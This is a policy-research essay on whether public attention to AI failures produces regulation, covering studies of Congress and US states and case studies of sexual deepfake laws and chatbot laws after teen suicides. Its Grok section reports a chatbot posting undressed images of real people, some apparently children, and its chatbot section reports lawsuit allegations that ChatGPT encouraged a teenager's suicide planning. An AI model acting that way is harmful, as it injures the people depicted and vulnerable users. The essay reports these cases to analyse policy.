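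Congress's interest in AI ethics also grew much more than the public's. Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets at the start of 2017 to about half of them by the end of 2019, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Something other than public interest probably persuaded members to take up the subject, and experts, campaign groups and the press are likely candidates. Over the same period, the share of the newspaper's AI articles that touched on ethics rose from around 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

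Experts seem to have been prominent in Sweden too. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, the most of any group, and politicians wrote 14. They treat this as preliminary evidence that academics are steering the debate. The evidence is weak, because the study didn't check whether politicians later did what the academics had asked for.

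Schiff's outcome is also far removed from regulation, since a member of Congress can tweet about AI every day without ever sponsoring a bill. A tweet takes even less effort than a speech, and the effect amounts to one or two extra tweets a week across all 535 members.

### Whom Congress follows

In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) asked the same question about politics in general. They followed 46 issues, none of them AI, through 651,116 tweets by members of the 2013–14 Congress. They compared these with tweets from 36 large media outlets, about 25,000 randomly chosen American users, 10,000 people who followed at least one major news outlet, and 10,000 supporters of each party. They counted users as supporters of a party if they followed at least three of its members of Congress and none from the other party. They used the previous seven days of tweets from every group to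 predict what each would discuss next.

Members of Congress shifted their attention most after their own party's supporters did. If supporters raised the share of their tweets about an issue from zero to 10 percent for one day, the model predicts that their party's members would increase their attention to it by a total of about 3 percentage points over the next 15 days. For the same shift among people who followed the news, the predicted increases were 2.25 points for Democrats and 1.75 for Republicans, and for the random sample they were 2 and 1.5.

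Those differences look modest, and a ten-point shift among ordinary users is unlikely because they tweet so little about politics. Barberá and colleagues conclude that members rarely follow the general public, though they found members slightly more responsive to it in 2014, an election year, than in 2013.

Schiff regards the finding that the public leads Congress on AI as partly contradicting this. The results may conflict less than that suggests, because the two studies define the public differently. Anyone who adds #AI to a tweet is already interested in the subject, and is probably more like the people who followed the news than the random sample. If so, both studies found that Congress follows people who care about an issue more than it follows the general public.

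If this is also true of AI failures, the size of an attention spike may matter less than who is paying attention. Ten million people might look up a strange chatbot story without contacting a politician, while a much smaller number of party activists could get a response. Republicans in Congress followed their supporters most closely on a scandal at the tax agency and on the troubled introduction of the Affordable Care Act, including the failures of its website. Both embarrassed a Democratic administration. AI failures have seldom been so easy to blame on a political party, so activists may have less reason to take them up.

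In these results, changes in news coverage were a stronger predictor of what members of Congress would discuss than the members' discussion was of coverage. News outlets also followed party supporters more than the general public. A count of news stories may therefore predict what Congress will discuss better than a count of searches, because many of the people searching are outside the groups that members follow.

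Barberá and colleagues call their analysis descriptive rather than causal, and the outcome they measure is also tweets. They treat attention as a first step, reasoning that politicians can't act on an issue they haven't noticed.

### News, searches and regulatory events

An informal analysis posted online in 2026 addresses the question more directly because its outcome is regulation. It combined worldwide news from GDELT with Google Trends data and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI events rose from 0.15 a month before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 1.00 a month afterwards.

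Those rates imply only about 14 events in the first eight years and 37 in the last three. American states alone considered more than 150 pieces of AI legislation between 2019 and 2022, according to *How new issues become polarized*, a study of early state AI policy, so the list must be a selection of prominent events. Someone choosing them by hand in 2026 could easily have missed minor rules from 2016, which would exaggerate the increase.

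The increase coincided with the most favourable sustained coverage of AI in the whole period and the largest rise in searches. This fits poorly with the idea that scandals drive regulation. A popular new product drew people's attention in late 2022, and regulators may respond to a technology becoming prominent whether or not the news about it is bad. But the average tone of world news is a crude measure, because thousands of positive product reviews could outweigh a few alarming stories that legislators took seriously.

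The analysis also tested whether the press leads the public. Search interest predicted more positive coverage later (p = 0.006), while coverage did not predict searches (p = 0.905). This seems to contradict the Chapel Hill research, in which the news shaped what voters thought important. The use of monthly data may explain the difference, since people often look something up within hours of reading about it, and monthly figures would hide that order. Coverage and searches rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.64.

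Once the model included searches, the volume of news coverage did not improve its predictions of regulation. News may affect policy only by raising public interest, or the two measures may overlap so much that news coverage adds little information.

The test of whether attention predicts regulation was inconclusive. It could not distinguish one leading to the other from laws, news and new AI capabilities all rising together. This is to be expected, because searches and regulation both jumped after the same product release, so the data contain little besides one very large event. A second or third jump in attention, without a rise in capabilities, would be far more informative than several more years of steady growth.

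### How long rules take

The same analysis estimates how long governments took to make binding rules, counting from the announcement of a new AI capability. It covers six milestones, among them ChatGPT, GPT-4, self-driving cars and the protein-prediction system AlphaFold 2, in four jurisdictions. It gives two versions of the median lag, and they differ a great deal:

| Jurisdiction | First version | Second version |
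|---|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months | 31 months |
| European Union | between 32.1 and 62.2 months | at least 62 months |

The second version has no median wait for the United States or the United Kingdom because too many of their waits had not ended by the end of 2025.

The difference for China probably comes from how the author counted milestones. China's first binding rule came 8.5 months after ChatGPT and 5.0 months after GPT-4. The releases were about three and a half months apart, so the same rule almost certainly ended both waits. The first version seems to count the two waits separately, which lowers a median based on six cases at most. The second version merges some milestones, which gives the slower cases more weight. Both versions rank China fastest of the four, but neither gives a reliable number of months.

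The European figures have a similar weakness. The lags for several capabilities all end with the EU's AI Act, so the most recent capability automatically has the shortest lag. The European Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, although lawmakers later added a chapter on the kind of model behind ChatGPT. A lag counted from ChatGPT's release therefore leaves out much of the time the law took.

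Response times also varied greatly by type of AI. For self-driving cars, binding rules took about nine and a half months in China and two years in the United States. No jurisdiction had binding rules in effect on systems like AlphaFold 2 by the end of 2025, five years after its debut, even though related tools could help someone design a toxin. Existing law allowed the quickest responses. About 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority banned it under a privacy law.

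These figures all measure the time from when a capability appears to when a rule follows, not the time from a scandal to a rule. A failure may come years after the capability appears, or never. If a car company demonstrates a self-driving system in 2017, a crash happens in 2023 and a rule follows in 2024, the measured lag is seven years, even though the rule came one year after the crash.

### Which states act

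Much of the newer research is about American states, mainly which of them act. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, grouped 385 state AI bills by theme and looked for combinations of conditions associated with many or few bills. Democratic-leaning states with young populations had many, as did rich states with Democratic governors. California and New York fit both descriptions. Three kinds of state had few: those with a Republican-leaning electorate, poor states with an old population, and states with an old population and a Republican governor.

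Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills* examines which kinds of states passed the relatively few bills that became law. Other political scientists have found that states with rising unemployment and inflation made less AI policy, and that bills backed by a large coalition were more likely to pass.

Denford and colleagues did not include news coverage, searches or incidents among their conditions, so their results don't rule out an effect of attention. A state's average age and income barely change from one month to the next, so they can help explain where bills appear but not when. National scandals reach every state at about the same time, so they can help explain the timing of bills but not the differences between states. A scandal could well set off a round of bills only in the states that were already inclined to act. A researcher would need dates and state characteristics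 in the same model to detect that.

Their results were weakest for bills on transparency, a theme that includes deepfakes and chatbots. The combinations they found explain only a small part of why some states had many of these bills, and the researchers suggest that policy entrepreneurs may matter more here than for other themes. Because some of the best-known AI scandals have involved deepfakes and chatbots, public attention could explain part of the rest, but so could a determined legislator or a model bill copied from state to state.

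Only one of these newer studies examines both state AI laws and search data, and it considers how laws affect public interest rather than how interest affects laws. *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (Nonnecke, 2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the number of AI-related laws in each state with search interest in ChatGPT and two other leading AI tools. It concludes that state laws do not hinder interest in AI and may even encourage it.

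The same correlation could also support the opposite theory, that interest in AI leads to laws. It seems more likely than either theory that the age and wealth of a state's population affect both. Young, well-off people probably use ChatGPT more, and Denford and colleagues found more AI bills in states with younger or richer populations. Searches and laws would then be correlated across states even if neither affected the other. Searches for ChatGPT are also a poor measure of alarm, because most people searching for it are presumably trying to open the program.

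### Matching failures to rules

Researchers have begun to separate failures by type. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies disease-tracking methods to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Software sorts the incidents by cause and type of harm. The model can then track incidents involving one kind of system, such as mental-health chatbots that give unsafe advice, and divide the number of incidents by a measure of how many people are exposed.

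The model uses Google Trends to help separate a real increase in risk from a burst of reporting caused by public attention. It also corrects for the delay between an incident and its report, which ranges from days to months. Any study of the lag between AI failures and legislation would need the same correction. If a chatbot harms someone in January, a legislator responds with a bill in February and the database dates the incident to March, the bill will seem to have come before the failure. However, the model estimates risk and does not include bills or laws as outcomes.

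No study described here tests whether attention to one type of AI failure is followed by rules on that type. Schiff's study comes closest, but its ethics frame combines biased software with unsafe cars, and its outcome is tweets rather than regulation. The 2026 analysis of news and searches measures regulation, but it pools all AI regulation and all attention to AI.

Pooling AI topics can produce both false positives and false negatives. If searches about sexual deepfakes surge in January and a state passes a law on self-driving trucks in March, a pooled test counts that as attention followed by regulation. If the state passes a deepfake law instead, the test might miss the connection, because searches for "AI" or "ChatGPT" are so numerous that the deepfake surge would barely change the total.

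A matched test would need separate search or news data for each failure type, and a list of laws sorted by the same types. Ten failure types over three years would give only 360 monthly readings of national attention, even if the test covered the laws of all 50 states. Most of those readings would show nothing unusual, so the result would depend on a small number of spikes. For each spike, a researcher would have to check whether the bill predated the scandal.

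## Sexual deepfakes: from a New Jersey school to Grok

Sexual deepfakes are realistic images or videos, made or altered with AI, that show a real person naked or in a sexual act, almost always without consent. They suit a matched test because they caused three large attention spikes in just over two years and many laws name them directly. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) also found signs that, among AI incidents, those involving deepfakes create the greatest demand for legislation.

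### Before the spikes

The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. By September 2019 the company Deeptrace had found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them pornographic. Much of the public debate at the time was about fake videos of politicians.

Virginia passed the first state law on sexual deepfakes in March 2019, by extending its 2014 revenge porn statute to cover fake images. The law took effect on 1 July, a few days after the news site Motherboard exposed DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into nudes. The governor had signed the law three months earlier, so it was not a response to the app. In October 2019 California passed a law, supported by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, that gave victims the right to sue.

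Texas, Minnesota and New York made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime in 2023, before the first of the three big spikes in attention. There had been smaller bursts of coverage, including one that January about deepfakes of women who stream video games. Still, legislatures were able to act on sexual deepfakes without a national scandal.

### Westfield, October 2023

In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that male classmates had used AI to make nude images of them from ordinary photographs. The images passed between students' phones, so there is no view count, and the closest thing to a measure of attention is how quickly news coverage spread. The school told parents on 20 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story on 2 November, and national television networks followed within days. One of the girls, 14-year-old Francesca Mani, began campaigning for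 new laws almost immediately with her mother, Dorota.

Two of the bills they supported were older than the incident. In May 2023, Congressman Joseph Morelle had proposed a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes. New Jersey state senator Kristin Corrado had also introduced a bill earlier that year, after reading that people were using deepfakes to get around revenge porn laws. Her bill had stalled, and she thought the attention to Westfield would help it. Tom Kean Jr., who represented Westfield in Congress, introduced a new bill in November, but it would have required labels on AI-generated content, which would not have helped the girls much. A similar bill had been in the Senate since July.

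New Jersey's governor signed a deepfake law in April 2025, with Mani present, more than 17 months after the incident. A similar case at Issaquah High School, near Seattle, in autumn 2023 drew far less national coverage. A state senator's daughter who attended the school testified for a bill, and Washington State had a law by March 2024. If bigger spikes led to faster responses, New Jersey should have acted first.

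### Taylor Swift and the DEFIANCE Act

On 24 and 25 January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post got about 47 million views in roughly 17 hours before X suspended the account. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. The view count shows how widely the images spread, but it includes people who went looking for them and is a poor measure of how many were alarmed.

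Politicians responded within days. A Missouri legislator proposed a "Taylor Swift Act", and on 30 January a bipartisan group of senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act. It is hard to tell from the six-day lag whether somebody had already written the bill. So short a lag would usually suggest it, but the bill mostly extends a federal right to sue over real intimate images that Congress created in 2022, and a short amendment doesn't take long to write. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, a campaign group, says in Action Network's *Tell Congress to Pass The DEFIANCE Act* that it worked with victims and Congress on the draft.

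The current version of the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who knowingly make or share a sexual deepfake without consent, and people who request and receive one. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks legislators' positions, lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could sue for up to ten years after finding the image, or until they are 28 if they found it as children.

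The Senate passed the first version in July 2024, but the House of Representatives never voted on it, so the bill expired when that Congress ended. Its sponsors introduced a new version in May 2025, and the Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, during the Grok scandal. It then stalled in the House again. In November 2026 Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol to ask for a vote, as CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*.

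The delay may have little to do with deepfakes. The bill's leading sponsor in the House is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays a report that Republican leaders held the bill back to deny her a success before a possible presidential run. That account relies on unnamed sources, but a lack of public attention is not a convincing explanation either, since the bill had passed the Senate twice with support from both parties. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future also blames the House leadership, and warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start over if there is no vote before the House breaks in December.

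### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The federal law that did pass began with a case few people had heard of. In October 2023, the same month as the Westfield case, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, made nude deepfakes of her and other girls and posted them on Snapchat. Her family spent almost nine months trying to get the images removed, and succeeded only after the office of their senator, Ted Cruz, contacted the company.

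Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, five months after the Swift images. The Senate passed it in December. It was then part of a large spending package that collapsed for unrelated reasons, so the sponsors had to reintroduce it in January 2025. The First Lady, Melania Trump, began supporting the bill in March. The House passed it by 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

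The Act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. This part took effect at once, but platforms had another year to prepare for their duties under the Act. Since 19 May 2026, they must give people a way to report such images and must remove them, along with copies, within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties and explains them in a notice reprinted by Hays Post (2026).

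At the signing, more than a year had passed since a major deepfake scandal was in the news. This gap supports the distinction between agenda windows and decision windows.

### Grok, January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly to posts on X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Musk joined in by having Grok put his head on a man in a bikini, which drew much more attention to the trend, according to Mike Masnick of Techdirt. As reporters pointed out that some of the people pictured were children, Musk warned that users who made illegal images would face consequences.

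The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted images of people in swimwear as well as nudes. Like the view count of the Swift post, this estimate is a better measure of the failure itself than of public concern.

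The first official responses used existing powers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one later that month.

Most of Britain's new rules were written before the Grok controversy. Parliament had made it a crime to create intimate deepfakes in the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025, but the government had not brought the offence into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's note, credits the controversy with prompting the government to do so, and the offence took effect on 6 February. This is a clear case of a spike in attention changing only the timing of a rule.

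The British ban on nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into nudes, is similar. England's Children's Commissioner had called for one in April 2025, and the government promised it in mid-December, about two weeks before the scandal. It became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received royal assent on 29 April. Since 29 June, anyone who makes or supplies such a tool can go to prison for up to three years. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who had not consented.

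The same Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and to stop people uploading them again, as MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) summarises. It also lets the government set up a secure list of abusive images that platforms can recognise and block, according to uktech.news' *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

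The European Union's ban looks more like a real effect of the scandal. The package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it didn't mention nudification. Lawmakers added the ban after the Grok episode, and Parliament approved the amended package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Parliament had asked for action on nudification apps in a non-binding resolution in November 2025, but no rule had been drafted. Adding a clause to a related bill that had to pass soon anyway was much quicker than starting a new law.

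The table compares the rules with the spike that came closest before their adoption or activation. The last two columns count from the spike.

| Rule | Nearest spike | Was there a text before it? | Time to adoption | Time to taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act | Swift | Unclear | Not adopted after 34 months | – |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Swift | No | 16 months | 28 months |
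| UK offence of creating deepfakes | Grok | Yes, already enacted | – | About 1 month |
| UK ban on nudification tools | Grok | Already promised | About 4 months | About 6 months |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Grok | No, but the package existed | About 5 months | 11 months |

### Would the rules have helped?

All five measures address sexual deepfakes by name or description, so they match the failure closely compared with the airport and school-security laws that Birkland studied. The match is weaker when each rule is applied to the original incident.

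The Swift post drew 47 million views in the roughly 17 hours it was online, and a platform could have left it up that long without breaking the 48-hour rule. The removal duty fits Berry's case much better, because the images stayed up for months. In Westfield, the federal crime might have applied to boys who shared the images online, but it does not cover making a deepfake without sharing it.

American law covers Grok's deepfakes less well. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers images that show uncovered intimate parts or sexual conduct, but many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis. The Act also applies to people who publish images and platforms that host them, rather than to companies that supply the software. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who "knowingly" make deepfakes, and a court would have to decide whether that could include the company behind a chatbot.

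Nudification bans are meant to fill this gap. The EU rule prohibits AI systems that create realistic media showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. Providers can still sell a system if it has adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). A general image generator can stay on the market if it blocks such requests. The rule's wording may not cover the bikini pictures.

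Minnesota has gone furthest in the United States, with its own ban. Legislators were already considering it in early 2025, well before the Grok scandal. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick, who has no sympathy for nudification apps, argued at Techdirt that the ban was drafted far too broadly and that xAI had a good First Amendment case. If the courts agree, Minnesota won't be able to enforce the ban.

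### Enforcement so far

The EU ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. That morning, Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Many appeared to rely on users ticking a box to confirm consent.

Mantzarlis and Shultz also uploaded a photorealistic image of a person who doesn't exist to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. Using an invented person avoided harming anyone, but the test could not prove a breach because the ban protects identifiable people. They suggest that regulators will need to see how the sites process photographs, or run tests with real images donated for the purpose.

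A check on the first day is a harsh test of any law, and one site was already gone. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that the site operated under Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has herself been a target of deepfakes, was critical: "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras."

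The European Commission has started with the companies that lead users to the apps, requesting information from Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). National authorities and the EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission's draft guidelines on what the ban covers are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

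American enforcement of the removal duty has also begun gently. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the duty took effect in May 2026. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a complaint site if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. These are normal first steps for a regulator and carry no financial penalty.

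In Britain, the Home Office published its police guidance on the nudification offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October, more than three months after the offence came into force. The record on older offences gives little reason to expect many convictions. Refuge, a charity for victims of domestic abuse, calls conviction rates for intimate image abuse "woefully low" and wants mandatory training for police and prosecutors.

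Older laws have produced more visible results against individual Grok users. American police have arrested several people for using it to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X. Victims have sued xAI, and xAI has sued a user.

### Objections to the removal duty

The strongest criticism of the TAKE IT DOWN Act concerned the 48-hour rule rather than the new crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other digital-rights groups argued that platforms would delete lawful material, including news, art and consensual pornography, because checking a request properly takes longer than two days. Platforms also have an incentive to delete, since they risk a penalty if they keep an image up and the Act protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith.

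Critics also faulted the TAKE IT DOWN Act for lacking two protections found in American copyright law, which lets people contest the removal of material they posted and penalises knowingly false claims. President Trump added to their concern in March 2025 by telling Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the criminal provisions but opposed the removal duty, so objections came from victims' advocates as well as free-speech groups.

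Supporters reply that the duty covers a narrow class of images and that a request takes some effort. In *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, for example, Playboy asks for a signature, the location of the image, a good-faith statement that there was no consent, and contact details. Supporters also point to the harm caused by delay. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* quotes Hanna Basha, a lawyer who represented a victim of revenge porn, asking why the British deadline should be 48 hours rather than 24 or 12.

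These replies answer only part of the objection. A moderator can see that a picture shows a naked person but usually can't tell whether that person agreed to it, and a dishonest complainant can sign a form. How much this matters depends on how many false requests platforms receive. The British version may leave more room for judgment, because it requires "proportionate systems and processes" for taking images down, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

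The DEFIANCE Act avoids most of this problem because a court decides each case and platforms do not have to delete anything on request. Fight for the Future supports it partly for that reason.

### Victims or spikes?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act suggests that a determined family with a well-placed senator can matter more than a famous scandal. Berry's case drew little national coverage when it happened, and the Act's removal duty addresses her family's complaint. The Issaquah case suggests the same. But these examples were found by working backward from laws that passed, and other families surely wrote to their senators without success. The Swift images may also have made Cruz's colleagues more willing to listen in June 2024, which voting records would not show.

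Campaigning by victims, Hilton's fame and two spikes in public attention were not enough to get the DEFIANCE Act passed into law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had a Republican sponsor and the First Lady's backing in a Congress that Republicans controlled, while the DEFIANCE Act's best-known champion in the House was a Democrat whom Republicans may not have wanted to help. The comparison is imperfect because the bills also differ in substance: the TAKE IT DOWN Act creates a crime and a duty to remove images, while the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue.

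In Britain, the influence of campaigning is easier to separate from that of the scandal. Refuge attributes the offence of creating intimate deepfakes to years of work by survivors, academics, civil society and members of Parliament. The dates support this, because Parliament had enacted the offence six months before Grok began generating undressed images of people on X. Campaigners had also been urging the government to bring the offence into force, but it did so only after the scandal, within about five weeks.

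## Chatbots and teenage suicide

By 1 September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, programs that hold long, personal conversations with a user, often as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Legislators arguing for these laws have often cited two teenagers who died by suicide, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine. Most public information about the chatbots' part in their deaths comes from lawsuits by their families, and the central claims are allegations.

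### Two deaths, two lawsuits

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had hired them. Garcia alleged that her son had become isolated over months of sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that he had told it about his suicidal thoughts. In December, another mother sued, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had introduced her autistic 17-year-old to the idea of self-harm.

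In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle, and Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. They also settled four other cases, according to a CNN report carried by the local station KION.

Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing them. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The parents also say OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it did with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to (Bloomberg Government's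 *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)).

OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in a court filing that Raine had broken ChatGPT's terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Metz reported for Bloomberg that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine suit among them.

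### How much attention each case drew

Neither case has a view count like the one for the Taylor Swift images. Searches for "ChatGPT" or "Character.AI" mostly reflect use of the programs. Searches for the boys' names would be a better measure of public attention, though many people probably remember the story but not the name.

Indirect evidence suggests that the Raine case drew more attention than the Setzer case. Setzer's story was national news within days of his mother's suit, but it concerned an app with about 20 million monthly users that many legislators had probably never opened. The Raine case concerned ChatGPT, which had around 700 million weekly users by August 2025, and California later named a law after Raine. These facts indicate lasting prominence but don't show how sharply attention spiked in either case.

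Both spikes began with a lawsuit. The public first heard of Setzer almost eight months after his death. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had also used Character.AI, died before him, in November 2023, but her case became widely known only when her family sued in September 2025. The two cases allow a rough comparison of similar alleged harms with and without publicity. Peralta's death, which was not widely known, led to no visible official response for nearly two years.

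It also means these were not focusing events in Birkland's strict sense, because lawyers and campaign groups chose when the public would learn of them. Some of those groups had experience from earlier fights over social media. The lawyer for Garcia and the four other families who settled works at the Social Media Victims Law Center.

### Which measures came first?

New York acted first. It put rules on AI companions into its state budget in May 2025, three months before the Raine suit.

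California's SB 243 was also under way by then. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)* (2025) dates its introduction to 30 January 2025, about three months after Garcia sued. The legislature's 2024 session had ended before she filed, so the bill could not practically have been introduced much earlier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025) quotes a statement by the bill's author, state senator Steve Padilla, that the death of "a teenager in Florida" had made the danger evident. StateScoop (2025) reported that Garcia joined Padilla on stage that July to promote the bill.

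That is good evidence that Setzer's case prompted the bill, but some of its contents came from elsewhere. In Kingdon's terms, a new problem was joined to a proposal that was already partly developed. The first version barred chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, an idea from the older argument about addictive social media. California already had a law on "addictive feeds". The committee's analysis also quoted a warning about "addictive intelligence" from August 2024, two months before Garcia's suit.

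| Measure | Drafted before the Raine suit? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | Yes, and already enacted | Became law in May 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Yes, and through the state Senate | Became law in October 2025 |
| California bill to keep unsafe chatbots from minors | Yes | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Federal GUARD Act | No | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026 |
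| California's SB 1119 | No | Became law in September 2026 |
| New York's S 9051 | No | Became law in October 2026 |

The Raine case therefore cannot have caused either of the 2025 laws. It could still have helped SB 243 pass, but the bill already had strong support. No senator had voted against it in committee, and the state Senate had approved it 28 to 5 in June.

The text of SB 243 did change after the suit, but it became weaker. As of 3 July, the bill still required companies to take steps against manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, and to remind all users every three hours that the chatbot was artificial (California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025)). By 4 September, nine days after the Raines sued, the bill no longer limited engagement tactics. Adults would get a notice only if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human (California Legislature), and the three-hour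 reminders applied only to users the company knew were minors.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025), a summary for the final vote, says that the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill and remove outside audits. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, had endorsed the bill in February, and California's paediatricians had backed it by April, but neither is on the final list of supporters. The state Senate then passed the weaker bill by 33 to 3, according to Senator Padilla's office (2025).

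The best-known death made headlines just as the companies' allies were winning concessions. The bill might have lost even more without the publicity, though this can't be determined from the votes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October. Hours later, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), he vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. The vetoed bill would have addressed the Raine allegations more directly than the one he signed.

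### Washington's response

On 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raine suit, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored chatbots that children use. The FTC opened this inquiry under an existing power and imposed no penalty.

The short lag between the Raine case and the inquiry doesn't show that the case prompted it, because another spike in attention had come less than two weeks earlier. In mid-August, Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and senators were demanding answers before the Raines sued.

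Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in late October, after bereaved parents, including Garcia and Raine's father, testified at a Senate hearing. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The day after the senators introduced the bill, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats.

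The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, and the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote in May, according to the law firm Covington (2026). A separate Senate package would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. The Commerce Committee approved it unanimously in August, but senators dismissed as inadequate a version the House had passed in June (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). As with the DEFIANCE Act, bipartisan support got the bills through committee but did not settle the dispute between the two chambers.

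### How the laws spread

State legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Some sources still cite an earlier version of that count, "nearly 100". Ten more states had joined New York and California by 1 September.

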